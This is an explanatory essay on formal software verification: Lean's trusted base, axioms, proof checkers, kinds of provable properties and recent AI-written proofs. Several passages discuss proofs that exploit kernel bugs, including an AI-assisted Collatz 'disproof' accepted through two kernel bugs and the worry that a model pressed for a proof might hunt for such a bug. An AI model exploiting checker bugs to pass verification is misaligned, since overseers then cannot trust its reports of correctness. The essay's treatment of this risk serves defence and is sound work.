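| The running program | Runtime library, operating system and processor | Runtime library, operating system and processor |

Lean's developers call Dafny's trusted base "vast" in their slides. They have an interest in the comparison, but Dafny does rely on an SMT solver, which is a large program, and a bug in the solver can make it accept a false formula.

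Lean's logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory is consistent together with the assumption that infinitely many very large infinite sets exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves that Lean and this extended set theory also prove exactly the same statements in second-order arithmetic, a language for talking about whole numbers and sets of them. Claims about what a program returns for a given input can be written in this language. Someone who accepts the extended set theory therefore has no separate reason to worry about Lean's logic for such claims, although the kernel may still implement the logic incorrectly.

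An axiom is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. Lean's three standard axioms are uncontroversial in ordinary mathematics. One of them makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. But authors can add their own axioms, and a single false one makes every statement provable. A theorem's assumptions can also hide a fault.

*On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) describes such a case. SP1 Hypercube is a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly on a RISC-V processor, an open processor design. Its developers and the security firm Nethermind used Lean to compare SP1's version of each instruction with the official formal description of RISC-V, which served as the hardware model. In one jump instruction, the processor is supposed to add two numbers, set the last binary digit of the sum to zero, and continue at the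 resulting address. SP1 did not set the digit to zero. The theorem about this instruction was still true because it assumed that the sum was divisible by four, which means the last digit is already zero.

RISC-V's standard tests exposed the omission. SP1 passed 62 of 64, with one failure caused by the omission and the other by an instruction that SP1 had never implemented. Gunton thinks the practical effect may be small, since compilers almost never produce jumps where the missing step matters. The kernel accepted the proof because the assumption was explicitly part of the theorem.

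A program that has been proved correct still depends on the compiler and the runtime, the library of routines that every compiled program needs. The blog post *who watches the watchers* reports a memory error in the Lean runtime used by a compression library that had been proved correct. Developers can replace a component they don't trust, but users then have to trust the replacement. For example, SampCert, a library that adds random noise to protect private data, uses its own translation tool instead of Lean's compiler.

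### Three checks on a delivered proof

The recipient of a finished proof can repeat the checking. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) lists four questions to ask about Lean code, particularly if a model wrote it: whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, whether it exploits a bug in the official kernel, and whether the formal statement means what its author claims. People have to judge the last question.

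Compiling a long proof can require a powerful computer. Anthropic asked the post's author to look at a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its models had written. The author put it in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because compiling Lean code can run arbitrary commands, including ones that delete files. The computer soon ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent the author a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled.

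The result also depends on the version of Lean. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied the four questions to the 26 Lean files behind the website's pages, which a model writes. Two of the files no longer compiled under the newest release. Only one of the 25 sets of instructions for checking the files named a release, so with the other 24, a reader's result depended on which version they had installed.

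A reader has to check the axioms to find out whether the code proves the theorem as stated. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof and records the gap as an axiom. The editor warns about a `sorry` in the theorem itself, but according to Lean's manual, the editor still displays a double check mark if the gap is in an earlier result that the theorem uses. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. If the list contains anything beyond the three standard axioms, the reader has to find out why. Some projects forbid additional axioms. For example, NASA JPL's *Zero-Axiom Policy*, for a library that handles the YAML data format, allows only the three standard ones and no `sorry` anywhere.

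Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why the list of axioms matters. The security firm produced a very short "proof" of the theorem that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. The proof exploited a bug in a function for handling text, not in the kernel, by having compiled code do a calculation that the kernel would normally do. Lean permits this because it is faster, but it records an axiom for each such calculation, so the shortcut appears in the list.

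Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for checking proofs from untrusted sources. The recipient writes the statement to prove in a separate file, along with a list of permitted axioms. Comparator builds the delivered proof in a sandbox, exports it, and checks outside the sandbox that it proves exactly that statement using only those axioms. It can then check the exported proof with a second kernel as well as the official one.

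### The kernel bug of July 2026

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) recounts that Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof three days later to a short proof of False, the statement in Lean that should never have a proof. Everything follows from False, so anyone who knew of the bug could have "proved" any theorem, including that a faulty program was correct.

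The kernel had failed to check one part of certain data type definitions. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report and released it the same day. De Moura describes the bug as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger it, because an earlier stage of processing catches the same error. The bug was therefore unlikely to have corrupted a proof by accident. It mattered mainly where a person, or a model pushed to produce a proof, might search for a bug to exploit. Comparator didn't protect against it when running only the official kernel.

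Nanoda didn't have this bug, but it had a different one, which its developer had fixed about a week before the report. Kumar's proof passed only because it exploited both bugs and he had checked it with an older version of nanoda. He believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

### Whether a second kernel helps

Responding to the episode in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compared storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. He would rather make the kernel smaller. Isabelle and its relatives derive complicated data types from a few basic principles outside the kernel, so a mistake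 in that work cannot produce a contradiction. Lean and Rocq handle such types inside the kernel, which is where this bug was.

Two days later, de Moura's postmortem gave counterexamples. A researcher at OpenAI, using an AI system specialised in cybersecurity, had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Because these mistakes came from a deliberate search, they don't show that nanoda has ever stopped a bad proof in practice, only that two separately written kernels tend to have different bugs. Separate authorship matters because a third kernel, lean4lean, had copied its handling of data types from the official one and had the same bug.

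Kernels also have an advantage over the panels of reviewing models described earlier. Two models can overlook the same subtle bug because they learned from similar text. Kernels carry out an exact procedure, so if they disagree about a proof, at least one has a fault that somebody can find and fix. Lean's Kernel Arena, a public test suite, collects examples that every kernel should accept and others that every kernel should reject. It now includes the Collatz exploit.

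Lean's developers have since acted on both arguments. They are simplifying the kernel and have made independent checks much easier to run. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and that one command runs a proof through all five, including the official one.

One of the four, con-leche, comes with a proof of correctness. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory, so if the set theory is consistent, con-leche can never accept a proof of False. It checks the whole of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about 100 seconds on eight threads. But Lean's compiler and runtime could introduce an error, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that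 the Rust version follows the same checking algorithm. For a compiler or runtime bug to let a wrong proof pass both versions, Lean and Rust would need to have similar bugs.

This is somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked con-leche's proof. A bug in the official kernel could have let an invalid proof through, but the proof would have had to trigger the bug by accident, since nobody was trying to exploit it. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, the people who rushed to check it used con-leche.

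Proof size is becoming a problem for this kind of checking. One recent proof in information theory runs to more than 50 million lines, and de Moura writes that exporting a whole project and rechecking it from the beginning does not scale that far. His team is working on a more compact export format and on ways to recheck only what has changed. Proofs about programs are usually much smaller. The compiler proof that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote had 7,800 lines, and at that size, running several kernels takes very little effort compared with writing the proof.

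## Which claims about software can be proved?

A function that returns the larger of two integers can be specified in one line, but a specification for an operating system can take thousands. People who call such a system "verified" may have proved anything from one narrow property to a complete description of its behavior. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick sorts these claims on two scales. The first is the strength of the property, from "no division by 0" to full agreement with a specification, and the second is how much the version of the system used in the proof differs from the one that actually runs.

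### From never crashing to full agreement

The weakest claim that is still worth proving is that a program never does anything meaningless, such as reading past the end of a list. Whenever the program uses element i of a list a, this must hold:

0 ≤ i < length(a)

Similar conditions rule out null pointers, division by zero and numbers too large to store. As with Verus's overflow check, nobody has to specify these conditions, but a program that does nothing satisfies all of them.

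seL4, the operating system core from Kleppmann's example, meets these conditions as a by-product of a stronger theorem. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proof Implies* lists buffer overflows, null pointers, memory leaks and arithmetic overflows among the errors that cannot occur in the verified code if the proof's assumptions hold. The stronger theorem is functional correctness. If K ⇓ B means that K can run with behaviour B, it has roughly this form:

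for every behaviour B, if the C code ⇓ B, then the specification ⇓ B

So seL4's C code never does anything that its specification doesn't allow. Researchers could then work from the specification, which is simpler than the code. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, they proved that an application running on seL4 cannot change another application's data, interfere with its access to resources or learn its information without authorisation.

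Amazon chose a cheaper route for Cedar, a language for access rules such as "interns may not create task lists". An application sends Cedar a request, and Cedar allows or denies it according to one rule:

allowed ⇔ at least one permit policy matches and no forbid policy matches

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team wrote this rule and most of the rest of the language as a short Lean program that serves as the specification. The team then proved seven properties of it. For example, the order of the policies makes no difference, and a policy that passes Cedar's validator never causes a type error. The proofs about the validator took most of the work and exposed four bugs.

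Cedar's production engine is a separate Rust program, about nine times as long. The team proved nothing about it, but they run both programs on millions of random inputs and compare the answers. These comparisons and other random tests of the Rust code found 21 more bugs. In 2024 the team considered the tools for proving things about Rust too limited, but those tools have since improved. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) translated production Rust code from two cryptographic systems into Lean and proved that one of the functions returns exactly what a mathematical definition requires. Their proofs are about the Lean translation, so the translator is part of the trusted base.

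### Round trips and fast versions

Some programs come in pairs, which makes a specification easy to write. Decoding should undo encoding:

for every x, decode(encode(x)) = x

*Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (Ramananandro, Ebner and colleagues, 2025) proves this round-trip property for EverCBOR, a library that reads and writes the binary data format CBOR. De Moura reports a similar theorem for an AI-written Lean version of the zlib compression library. The property alone doesn't show that the encoded data is in the right format, because two functions that return their input unchanged also satisfy it. The paper therefore also proves that EverCBOR agrees with a formal version of the CBOR standard.

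The equation also permits several encodings of the same value. An attacker could therefore change the bytes without changing their meaning, which is dangerous when a cryptographic program signs or fingerprints them. Ramananandro and colleagues rule this out with a second theorem. If parsing b₁ gives the value v from its first n₁ bytes, and parsing b₂ gives the same v from its first n₂ bytes, then n₁ = n₂ and the first n₁ bytes of b₁ and b₂ are identical.

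Another pairing is a fast program with a simple one:

for every x, fast(x) = simple(x)

Amazon's s2n-bignum is a library of arithmetic on very large numbers for encryption. It contains heavily optimised routines that are hard to verify and slower versions that are easier to verify. In *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code*, Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) verify the slower version of a routine and then prove that the fast one is equivalent to it. The library has 615 routines, and the proofs about their results run to 860,000 lines.

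CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C, comes with an equivalence theorem for every program it compiles. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, states it for a source program S and compiled code C:

S safe ⇒ (for every behaviour B, C ⇓ B ⇒ S ⇓ B)

"Safe" means that S never performs an undefined operation such as dividing by zero. The compiled code may have fewer behaviours than S, because the C language sometimes leaves the order of evaluation open and the compiler has to pick one. If someone has proved that every behaviour of S is acceptable, the theorem implies that every behaviour of the compiled code is acceptable too. A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, so users still have to run CompCert on their program to find out whether it accepts it.

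According to CompCert's documentation, a program's "behaviour" consists of its input and output operations and whether and how the program ends. Running time and memory use are not part of it.

### Several processors and a power cut

An operating system has no single result to compare with a specification, since it is supposed to run until somebody turns it off. The usual approach is to prove an invariant I, much as for a loop. With s₀ as the starting state and s → s′ for one step of the machine, the conditions are

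I(s₀), and if I(s) and s → s′, then I(s′)

The property I therefore holds in every state the machine can reach. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) gives a proof of this kind for xv6, a small operating system from MIT. In the paper's model of a computer, a step can be part of an instruction on any of eight processor cores, a disk writing to memory, or a power failure.

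There are too many possible orders to check one by one. Even two cores that take ten steps each can interleave them in 184,756 ways. The proof instead tracks ownership. Code may read or write a memory location only if it owns that location, and taking a lock transfers ownership of whatever the lock protects. Each function can then be verified as if nothing else were running. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs in xv6. In one of them, xv6 changed the record of a process's parent without taking the right lock. They found it because the proof required ownership of that record, which the code didn't have.

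The invariants imply that programs cannot corrupt the memory of the operating system's core (its kernel), and that the files on disk stay consistent if the power fails at any moment. Another theorem describes what a user sees. If someone types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. After `echo xx > /sh`, which overwrites the program that reads commands, the theorem allows any output.

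xv6 has 6,657 lines of code. The development in Rocq has about 1.6 million lines, of which AI agents wrote some 1.27 million and other tools generated the rest. The two researchers designed the approach, typed about 6,000 mostly short prompts over 102 days, and spent less than $3,000 on Claude subscriptions.

### Progress, secrets and running time

A computer that never printed anything would satisfy the theorem about `echo`. Kaashoek and Zeldovich acknowledge this, and point out that anyone can start xv6 and see that it does print. Their theorems are safety properties, which say that nothing bad ever happens. A claim that something good eventually happens is a liveness property and needs a different definition. Mazzucato and colleagues define the states from which Q eventually holds by two rules:

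- If Q holds in s, then s is in eventually(Q).
- If s has at least one next state, and all its next states are in eventually(Q), then s is in eventually(Q).

The second rule refers to all next states because some instructions have more than one permitted outcome. On x86 processors, for example, a status bit called the sign flag may be 0 or 1 after a multiplication. Hoare's division program with y = 0 never reaches its postcondition, so applying these rules never adds its starting state to the set.

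The s2n-bignum proofs use this definition. The Cedar team proved that all the functions in its Lean program terminate, and seL4's developers proved that every system call terminates. Progress is harder to prove for a whole operating system because it also depends on things outside the program. A process waiting for a disk makes no progress if the disk never responds, so the theorem would have to assume that the disk responds.

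Secrecy differs from all these properties because no single run can show whether a secret influenced it. Mazzucato and colleagues use a routine that compares a secret key with submitted data and stops at the first mismatch. An attacker who measures the time learns how much of a guess was right, and can find a 16-byte key one byte at a time in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, instead of up to 2<sup>128</sup>. A safer routine always goes through all the data before it answers. Both return the same result for every input, so a specification of the result cannot tell them apart. The property has to compare two runs, from starting states s₁ and s₂:

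if public(s₁) = public(s₂), then events(s₁) = events(s₂)

The events are a proxy for time, and whether runs with equal events take equally long depends on the processor. De Moura describes the requirement as a ban on branches and memory access patterns that depend on secret data. Mazzucato and colleagues proved constant-time behaviour for several s2n-bignum routines in machine code. Proving it for C code wouldn't have been enough, because a compiler can satisfy a theorem like CompCert's, which ignores time, and still turn the safer routine into the leaky one.

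seL4's confidentiality theorem also compares runs. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) puts the effort at about 51 person-months and notes that the proof applies to the actual C code. It covers information that leaks through stored data, but not through timing. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) describes work to build on it for timing as well. The xv6 proof doesn't cover secrecy at all.

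Limits on time and memory have the simplest formula:

for every input x, time(x) ≤ T

Finding a T that is both correct and low enough to be useful requires a detailed description of a specific processor. *It's Time* (2016) reports that seL4 has a complete and sound analysis of worst-case running times on ARMv6 processors. Memory limits matter most when an attacker controls the input. CBOR data can contain lists inside lists, and a parser that uses more memory for each level will crash if the nesting is deep enough. Ramananandro and colleagues designed their parser to need the same amount of stack memory (working space for function calls) at any nesting depth.

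### Why Rice's theorem does not forbid any of this

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property. The only exceptions are properties that all programs have or that none do.

No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it always returns 0. If one existed, it could also be used to determine whether any program P finishes on a given input. We could write a new program that runs P on that input, discards the result and returns 0. The new program always returns 0 if P finishes and never returns anything if P doesn't, so checking whether it always returns 0 would settle whether P finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

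Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer every time. Programmers can still prove a particular program correct, and a verifier can be right about every program it accepts as long as it can reject others. Leroy notes that a tool that checks a compiler's output after each run must sometimes reject a correct translation, because no procedure can decide in general whether source and compiled code are equivalent. Programmers can make such rejections rarer by writing a program with its proof in mind, for instance by supplying the loop invariants.

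They can also use a language too simple for the theorem to apply. Cedar's designers left out loops so that a computer can always answer questions about policies, such as whether two sets of policies allow exactly the same requests. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) proves in Lean that five such analyses are sound and complete if the SMT solver they call is correct. On example applications, the solver answered each question in less than 40 milliseconds.

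Some programs have properties that no one has been able to prove. For example, a short program can halve a number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add one, repeating until it reaches 1. Proving that this program stops for every positive whole number would prove the Collatz conjecture, which is still unsolved. Everyday software rarely depends on problems like this. Programmers usually have a reason to expect their code to work, and a proof sets out that reason in detail.

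### Claims that nobody can state formally

A program can satisfy a complete specification and still be useless. "Useful" and "clear" have no agreed formal definition, so no one can prove that a program is either. A designer could require that every function of an app be at most two taps away and prove that the app meets this requirement, but users would still have to judge whether the app is clear.

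Even technical requirements can lack a formal statement. CompCert's proof leaves out preprocessing, the first stage of compiling C, partly because no mathematical specification of it exists. The Cedar team left its parser out of their Lean program and wrote that they weren't sure what they could prove about a parser.

Sometimes writing a specification reveals odd behaviour. In xv6, a program can stop a process by calling `kill` with the process's number. When a program called `kill(0)`, the system marked an unused slot in its process table as killed, and a later process that received the slot died as soon as it started. This violated none of the kernel's invariants, so proving safety alone would not have revealed it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed it because it made the specification of `kill` surprising. The seL4 developers still test verified code to find out whether the specified behaviour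 is what they intended.

### Claims about machines and the world

A precise, proved formal statement can also be about something other than the system people use. Andronick's scale of distance from reality describes how far such a statement is from the real system, and the four main systems are at different points on it.

| System | What the main theorem is about | Parts of the running system outside it |
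|---|---|---|
| seL4 | The C code and, on some processors, the compiled binary | About 340 lines of assembly on ARM, 1,200 lines of start-up code, cache management |
| CompCert | Translation from a structured form of C to a structured form of assembly language | Preprocessing, assembling and linking |
| Cedar | A Lean program | The Rust engine, including its parser |
| xv6 | The bytes of the compiled kernel, on a model of a RISC-V computer | The actual hardware |

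The facts a program relies on are even further from what can be proved. Cedar can guarantee that a policy against interns creating task lists will block everyone in the interns group. But if the company forgot to add a new intern to the group, the policy won't block that intern, even though every theorem about Cedar is still true.

The philosopher James Fetzer made a general argument from this gap in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). It runs roughly as follows:

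1. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from certain premises, not that the premises are true.
2. An abstract machine has exactly the properties its definition gives it, so a proof about a program on an abstract machine can be conclusive.
3. A program that somebody actually runs causes events in a physical machine.
4. Only observation can support claims about what a physical machine will do, and observation never makes them certain.
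5. Therefore no proof can guarantee what a program will do when it runs.

Defenders of verification usually accept the conclusion but deny that it counts against their work. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* states that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain and that people must check them by other means. If a cosmic ray changes the contents of memory, the theorem no longer applies, but earlier test results don't help either. The proof replaces trust in thousands of lines of code with trust in a list of explicit assumptions, which people can examine and test one at a time.

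Kaashoek and Zeldovich did test their model. They wrote 77 small programs, ran them on up to three implementations of RISC-V, and compared the results with the model. This exposed 35 discrepancies, many of them harmless but one serious. The disk in their model carried out requests in the order it received them, while the disk in QEMU, a program that imitates a computer, sometimes changed the order. They corrected the model and repaired the proof.

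The proof also revealed a mistake in xv6 that years of running it on QEMU had not. QEMU starts with a memory-management feature on by default, although under the official RISC-V specification it should be off. xv6 never turned the feature on itself, so it would have failed on hardware that followed the specification.

The record of seL4 also fits the reply. The seL4 Foundation, which has an interest in the result, reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code since researchers completed the proof in 2009. Over the same period, people found small defects in every area where the proof relies on unverified assumptions, including the start-up code, hardware and compilers.

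Fetzer's argument holds up better when a model leaves something out, because tests can compare a model with a machine only on behaviour that somebody thought to examine. seL4's confidentiality proof assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could leak, and the Foundation says it knows this to be false. That omission is at least documented. If nobody has noticed an omission, there is no stated assumption to test, and the proof will still pass every check.

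## What have models proved about real software?

Bursuc and colleagues published their vericoding benchmark, a set of 12,504 specifications, in September 2025. Models have improved so much since then that its results are now mainly useful as a baseline. Its success rates of 27 to 82 percent count a task as solved if at least one of nine models solved it, so they are higher than any single model achieved.

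| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| At least one of nine models | 82.2% | 44.2% | 26.8% |
| At least one of nine, tasks from VERINA | 87.3% | 46.8% | 25.4% |
| At least one of nine, tasks on very large integers | 48.4% | 4.8% | 12.9% |

Claude Opus 4.1 was the best single model in Dafny, and GPT-5 was the best in Verus and Lean. VERINA is an older benchmark of 189 Lean tasks, most of which the team also translated into Dafny and Verus. The three scores in its row cover much the same problems, but the highest is more than three times the lowest, so most of the difference comes from the languages and tools. Verus requires extra proofs about machine integers, which probably explains part of its lower score. Bursuc and colleagues think models did badly in Lean mostly because they had trained on mathematical theorems rather than programs.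 On CLEVER, another Lean benchmark, the nine models together solved only 8.1 percent of 161 tasks. By contrast, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that leading provers exceed 90 percent on olympiad-level mathematics.

The experiment also gave the models less feedback than a person gets. Someone writing a Lean proof can see after every step what remains to be proved, but the models received only an error report after each complete attempt.

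The tasks were small, and most had solutions under 100 lines. Models failed more often when the solution was long, but the length of the specification mattered less. Some of the successes were also easier than intended, because about a quarter of the solved tasks that the team inspected had a weak or badly translated specification.

### How far the benchmarks have moved

The rise "from 68 to 96 percent" that Bursuc and colleagues report comes from DafnyBench, a set of 782 Dafny programs. The model is given each program with its specification and has to restore the missing hints that the verifier needs, such as loop invariants. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) calls this localized repair, which is much easier than writing a verified program from scratch. The 96 percent is again the combined score of several models. The best single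 model's score rose from 68 percent in June 2024 (Claude 3 Opus) to 89 percent about a year later (Claude Opus 4.1).

By the autumn of 2026, agents could solve nearly all the tasks they attempted from at least one harder test, VeriSoftBench, a set of 500 Lean proof tasks about software. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that coding agents with no special tools solved between 93 and 100 of a subset of 100 tasks, though the other 400 may be harder.

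The software around the model mattered as much as the model. At a low effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 100 tasks with OpenAI's Codex but only 67 to 70 with OpenCode, another coding tool. It had the proof system introduced in the paper in both cases. A low score on a proof benchmark may therefore reflect a poor set-up rather than a model's inability to write proofs.

*AxDafny* (2026) tested models on a harder task in Dafny, writing both a solution to a competition problem and its proof. Models kept improving as they revised their work, gaining between 25 and 33 percent over 15 rounds. The researchers also translated the verified programs into Python and ran the competition's own tests on them, which helps guard against weak specifications.

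### A compression library written from scratch

Benchmarks don't show what happens when other people attack the finished program. lean-zip, the AI-written version of the zlib compression library that de Moura described, has been through such an attack. According to kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, ten agents built the library and its proofs autonomously. One of its main theorems is a round trip. In the form that Lean's developers presented in June 2026, it reads roughly:

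if size(data) ≤ limit, then decompress(compress(data, level), limit) = data

The theorem holds for every compression level, the setting that trades speed against file size, and for every limit, the largest output the caller will accept. An earlier version didn't let the caller choose a limit and applied only to data smaller than a gigabyte.

The round-trip theorem covers only files that lean-zip compressed itself. An attacker is more likely to send a file that no compressor would produce, and the theorem guarantees nothing about such a file. The theorem also doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller than the original.

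The blog's author had Claude test the library by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. The author first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't find out that the code was verified and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers on six parts of the library, including decompression and archive reading. It also added tools that detect memory errors and wrote 48 hostile files modelled on known weaknesses of zlib. The fuzzers tried 105.8 million inputs in about 19 hours.

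They found no memory error in the library's Lean code, but they found a serious one in the Lean runtime. When a program requests an array, the runtime adds a few bytes for its own records and reserves the total. If the request is large enough, the sum no longer fits in a 64-bit number and wraps around to a small one. The runtime then reserves a tiny block of memory, and the program writes far more data than the block can hold. Finding the larger of two integers by subtraction can fail through the same kind of overflow. Lean-zip's proofs didn't cover the runtime because it is part of the trusted base.

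The other fault was in lean-zip itself, in the archive parser, about which the agents had proved nothing. An archive records the size of each file inside it. The parser requested that much memory without checking the figure, so a false figure could make the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the figure with the real size of the archive.

The test can't really establish that the proofs produced the clean result. Lean checks array accesses and manages memory automatically, so most of the errors the fuzzers were looking for are hard to make in any Lean program, with or without theorems about it. Claude's assessment of the code credited Lean's type system. The round-trip theorem is about getting the right data back, and the memory tools would not have detected it if lean-zip had quietly returned the wrong bytes.

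The comparison with zlib is still fair for users, who care whether the library is safe, not which feature of Lean made it safe. One person spent a weekend setting up and supervising the attack. The post doesn't report how much time or money went into building the library.

### From random tests to proofs about 123 libraries

Rewriting the world's software in Lean would take a long time, even for agents. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem worked instead on C libraries that people already use. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the researchers report that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. (One of them is Nickolai Zeldovich, who also worked on the xv6 proof.)

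All 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. For each library, somebody had already written one or more entry points. An entry point is a small test program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to some part of the library. A fuzzer calls it again and again with different bytes and reports any crash. Claude turned these tests into theorems of roughly this form:

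for every input x smaller than 64 MB, the entry point run on x does not crash

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) puts the number of entry points at 239 and counts memory errors and failed assertions along with crashes.

This theorem was a clever choice because hardly anyone had to write a specification. "Does not crash" means about the same for an image decoder as for an XML parser, and the existing tests determined which parts of each library to examine. But the theorem is weak. A library that did nothing would satisfy it, and so would one with a fatal bug in a function that no entry point calls.

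Some of the theorems may be stronger than they look, though, because they also cover assertions, the checks that programmers write into code. Suppose an entry point compresses its input, decompresses the result and asserts that the output matches the original. Proving that this assertion never fails also proves that decompression recovers every input below the limit. The value of each theorem therefore depends on how carefully someone wrote the test.

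Trying to prove that a program never crashes is a good way to find bugs that make it crash. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including both logical and memory errors. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser.

For users, these bugs are better evidence of the method's value than the number of theorems. OSS-Fuzz had been testing the same libraries through the same entry points, and Anthropic writes that some of the bugs had escaped detection for years. Users also benefit from the fixes on any computer, whereas the theorems apply only to particular compiled programs. A library with a crash that can be reached from an entry point can't satisfy the theorem, so the proofs about such libraries must concern repaired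 versions and don't cover earlier releases.

The theorems are about machine code for RISC-V processors, in a formal model of the processor and of Linux. Working on compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler, but it also ties the proof to one compiled version, which few people run. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgment that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors. They also use glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, while Claude's proofs are about programs built with musl, a simpler library.

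Most memory errors in C source code would show up on both kinds of processor, so a proof for RISC-V is good evidence that the x86 version is safe. It doesn't prove the x86 version safe, because C leaves some behaviour undefined and compilers can handle it differently on each processor. The libraries also differ, so a bug in glibc could still crash a program whose musl version is provably safe.

OpenNET describes a stronger result from the same project, in which Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format. Like EverCBOR's agreement with the CBOR standard, this is closer to what a user means by "correct" than the no-crash theorems or lean-zip's round trip.

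### The same problem on ordinary processors

Leip works for Zellic, a security company that has begun the equivalent work for x86 with another company, V12. Their first published proof shows why Anthropic and Theorem started with RISC-V. Before a C program reaches the programmer's own code, the C library prepares memory and other resources. This involves around ten times as many distinct instructions with glibc on x86 as with musl on RISC-V.

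Even code that compares two pieces of text can be complicated. The musl function that does this, compiled for RISC-V, has 14 instructions, four of which are branches. On the processor Zellic used, glibc selects a version with 316 instructions and 45 jumps, which is written for speed and compares many characters at once. glibc calls this function during start-up, so the team had to reason about it before it could prove anything about the program it wanted to verify.

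The finished proof covers a program's execution from when Linux starts it until it exits. Every run that reaches the programmer's code ends in a specified way. The theorem doesn't rule out a crash during glibc's start-up, but it restricts what the program may do before crashing, including what it may print. It assumes one particular model of processor. It also assumes that Linux never refuses a request for memory and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. The team's model covers only single-threaded programs that contain their own copy of glibc, whereas most Linux programs load a shared copy when they start.

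Leip presents this as a research preview, and Zellic has a commercial reason to be optimistic about where the work leads, because it sells security services. But the project began only in mid-September 2026, and the proof came out on 30 October. Much of the work was on the processor model and glibc's start-up, and later proofs about other programs can reuse it.

### Copying Python into Lean

Claude's RISC-V proofs are about a program's actual bytes, but they mostly establish a weak property. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. Claude Opus 5.5 agents translated functions from CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into Lean and then proved theorems about the Lean copies.

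One of the functions works out how many numbers there are in a range. For a range that starts at lo, stops before hi and goes up in steps, CPython calculates

length = 1 + (hi − 1 − lo) / step

and ignores any remainder. From 0 to 10 in steps of 3, this gives 1 + 9/3 = 4, for the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9.

If lo is the smallest signed 64-bit integer and hi is the largest, their difference is too big for a signed 64-bit integer. CPython gets the right answer by first converting both to unsigned integers, which can be twice as large and wrap around predictably. The agents' Lean copy reproduces this wrapping, which a copy using mathematical integers would not have shown. But it leaves out CPython's check that the step isn't zero, and every proof assumes a nonzero step instead.

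By 9 November 2026 the agents had written 613,318 lines of Lean with 18,898 theorems and lemmas. The accepted work covered 16 percent of CPython. It covered 35 percent of the code for built-in types such as lists, but only 10 percent of the core of the interpreter and 9 percent of the standard library.

Lean checks every one of these proofs, but it can't check that the copy behaves like the C code. To check that, Andrews and Zhang have the agents run each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything, and have a second agent, which didn't write the copy, review the result. So far, 4,071 functions have passed. The evidence that the theorems apply to the software people use therefore comes from testing and a model's review, the two methods that proof was supposed to improve on. Cedar has a similar gap between its Lean program and its Rust engine.

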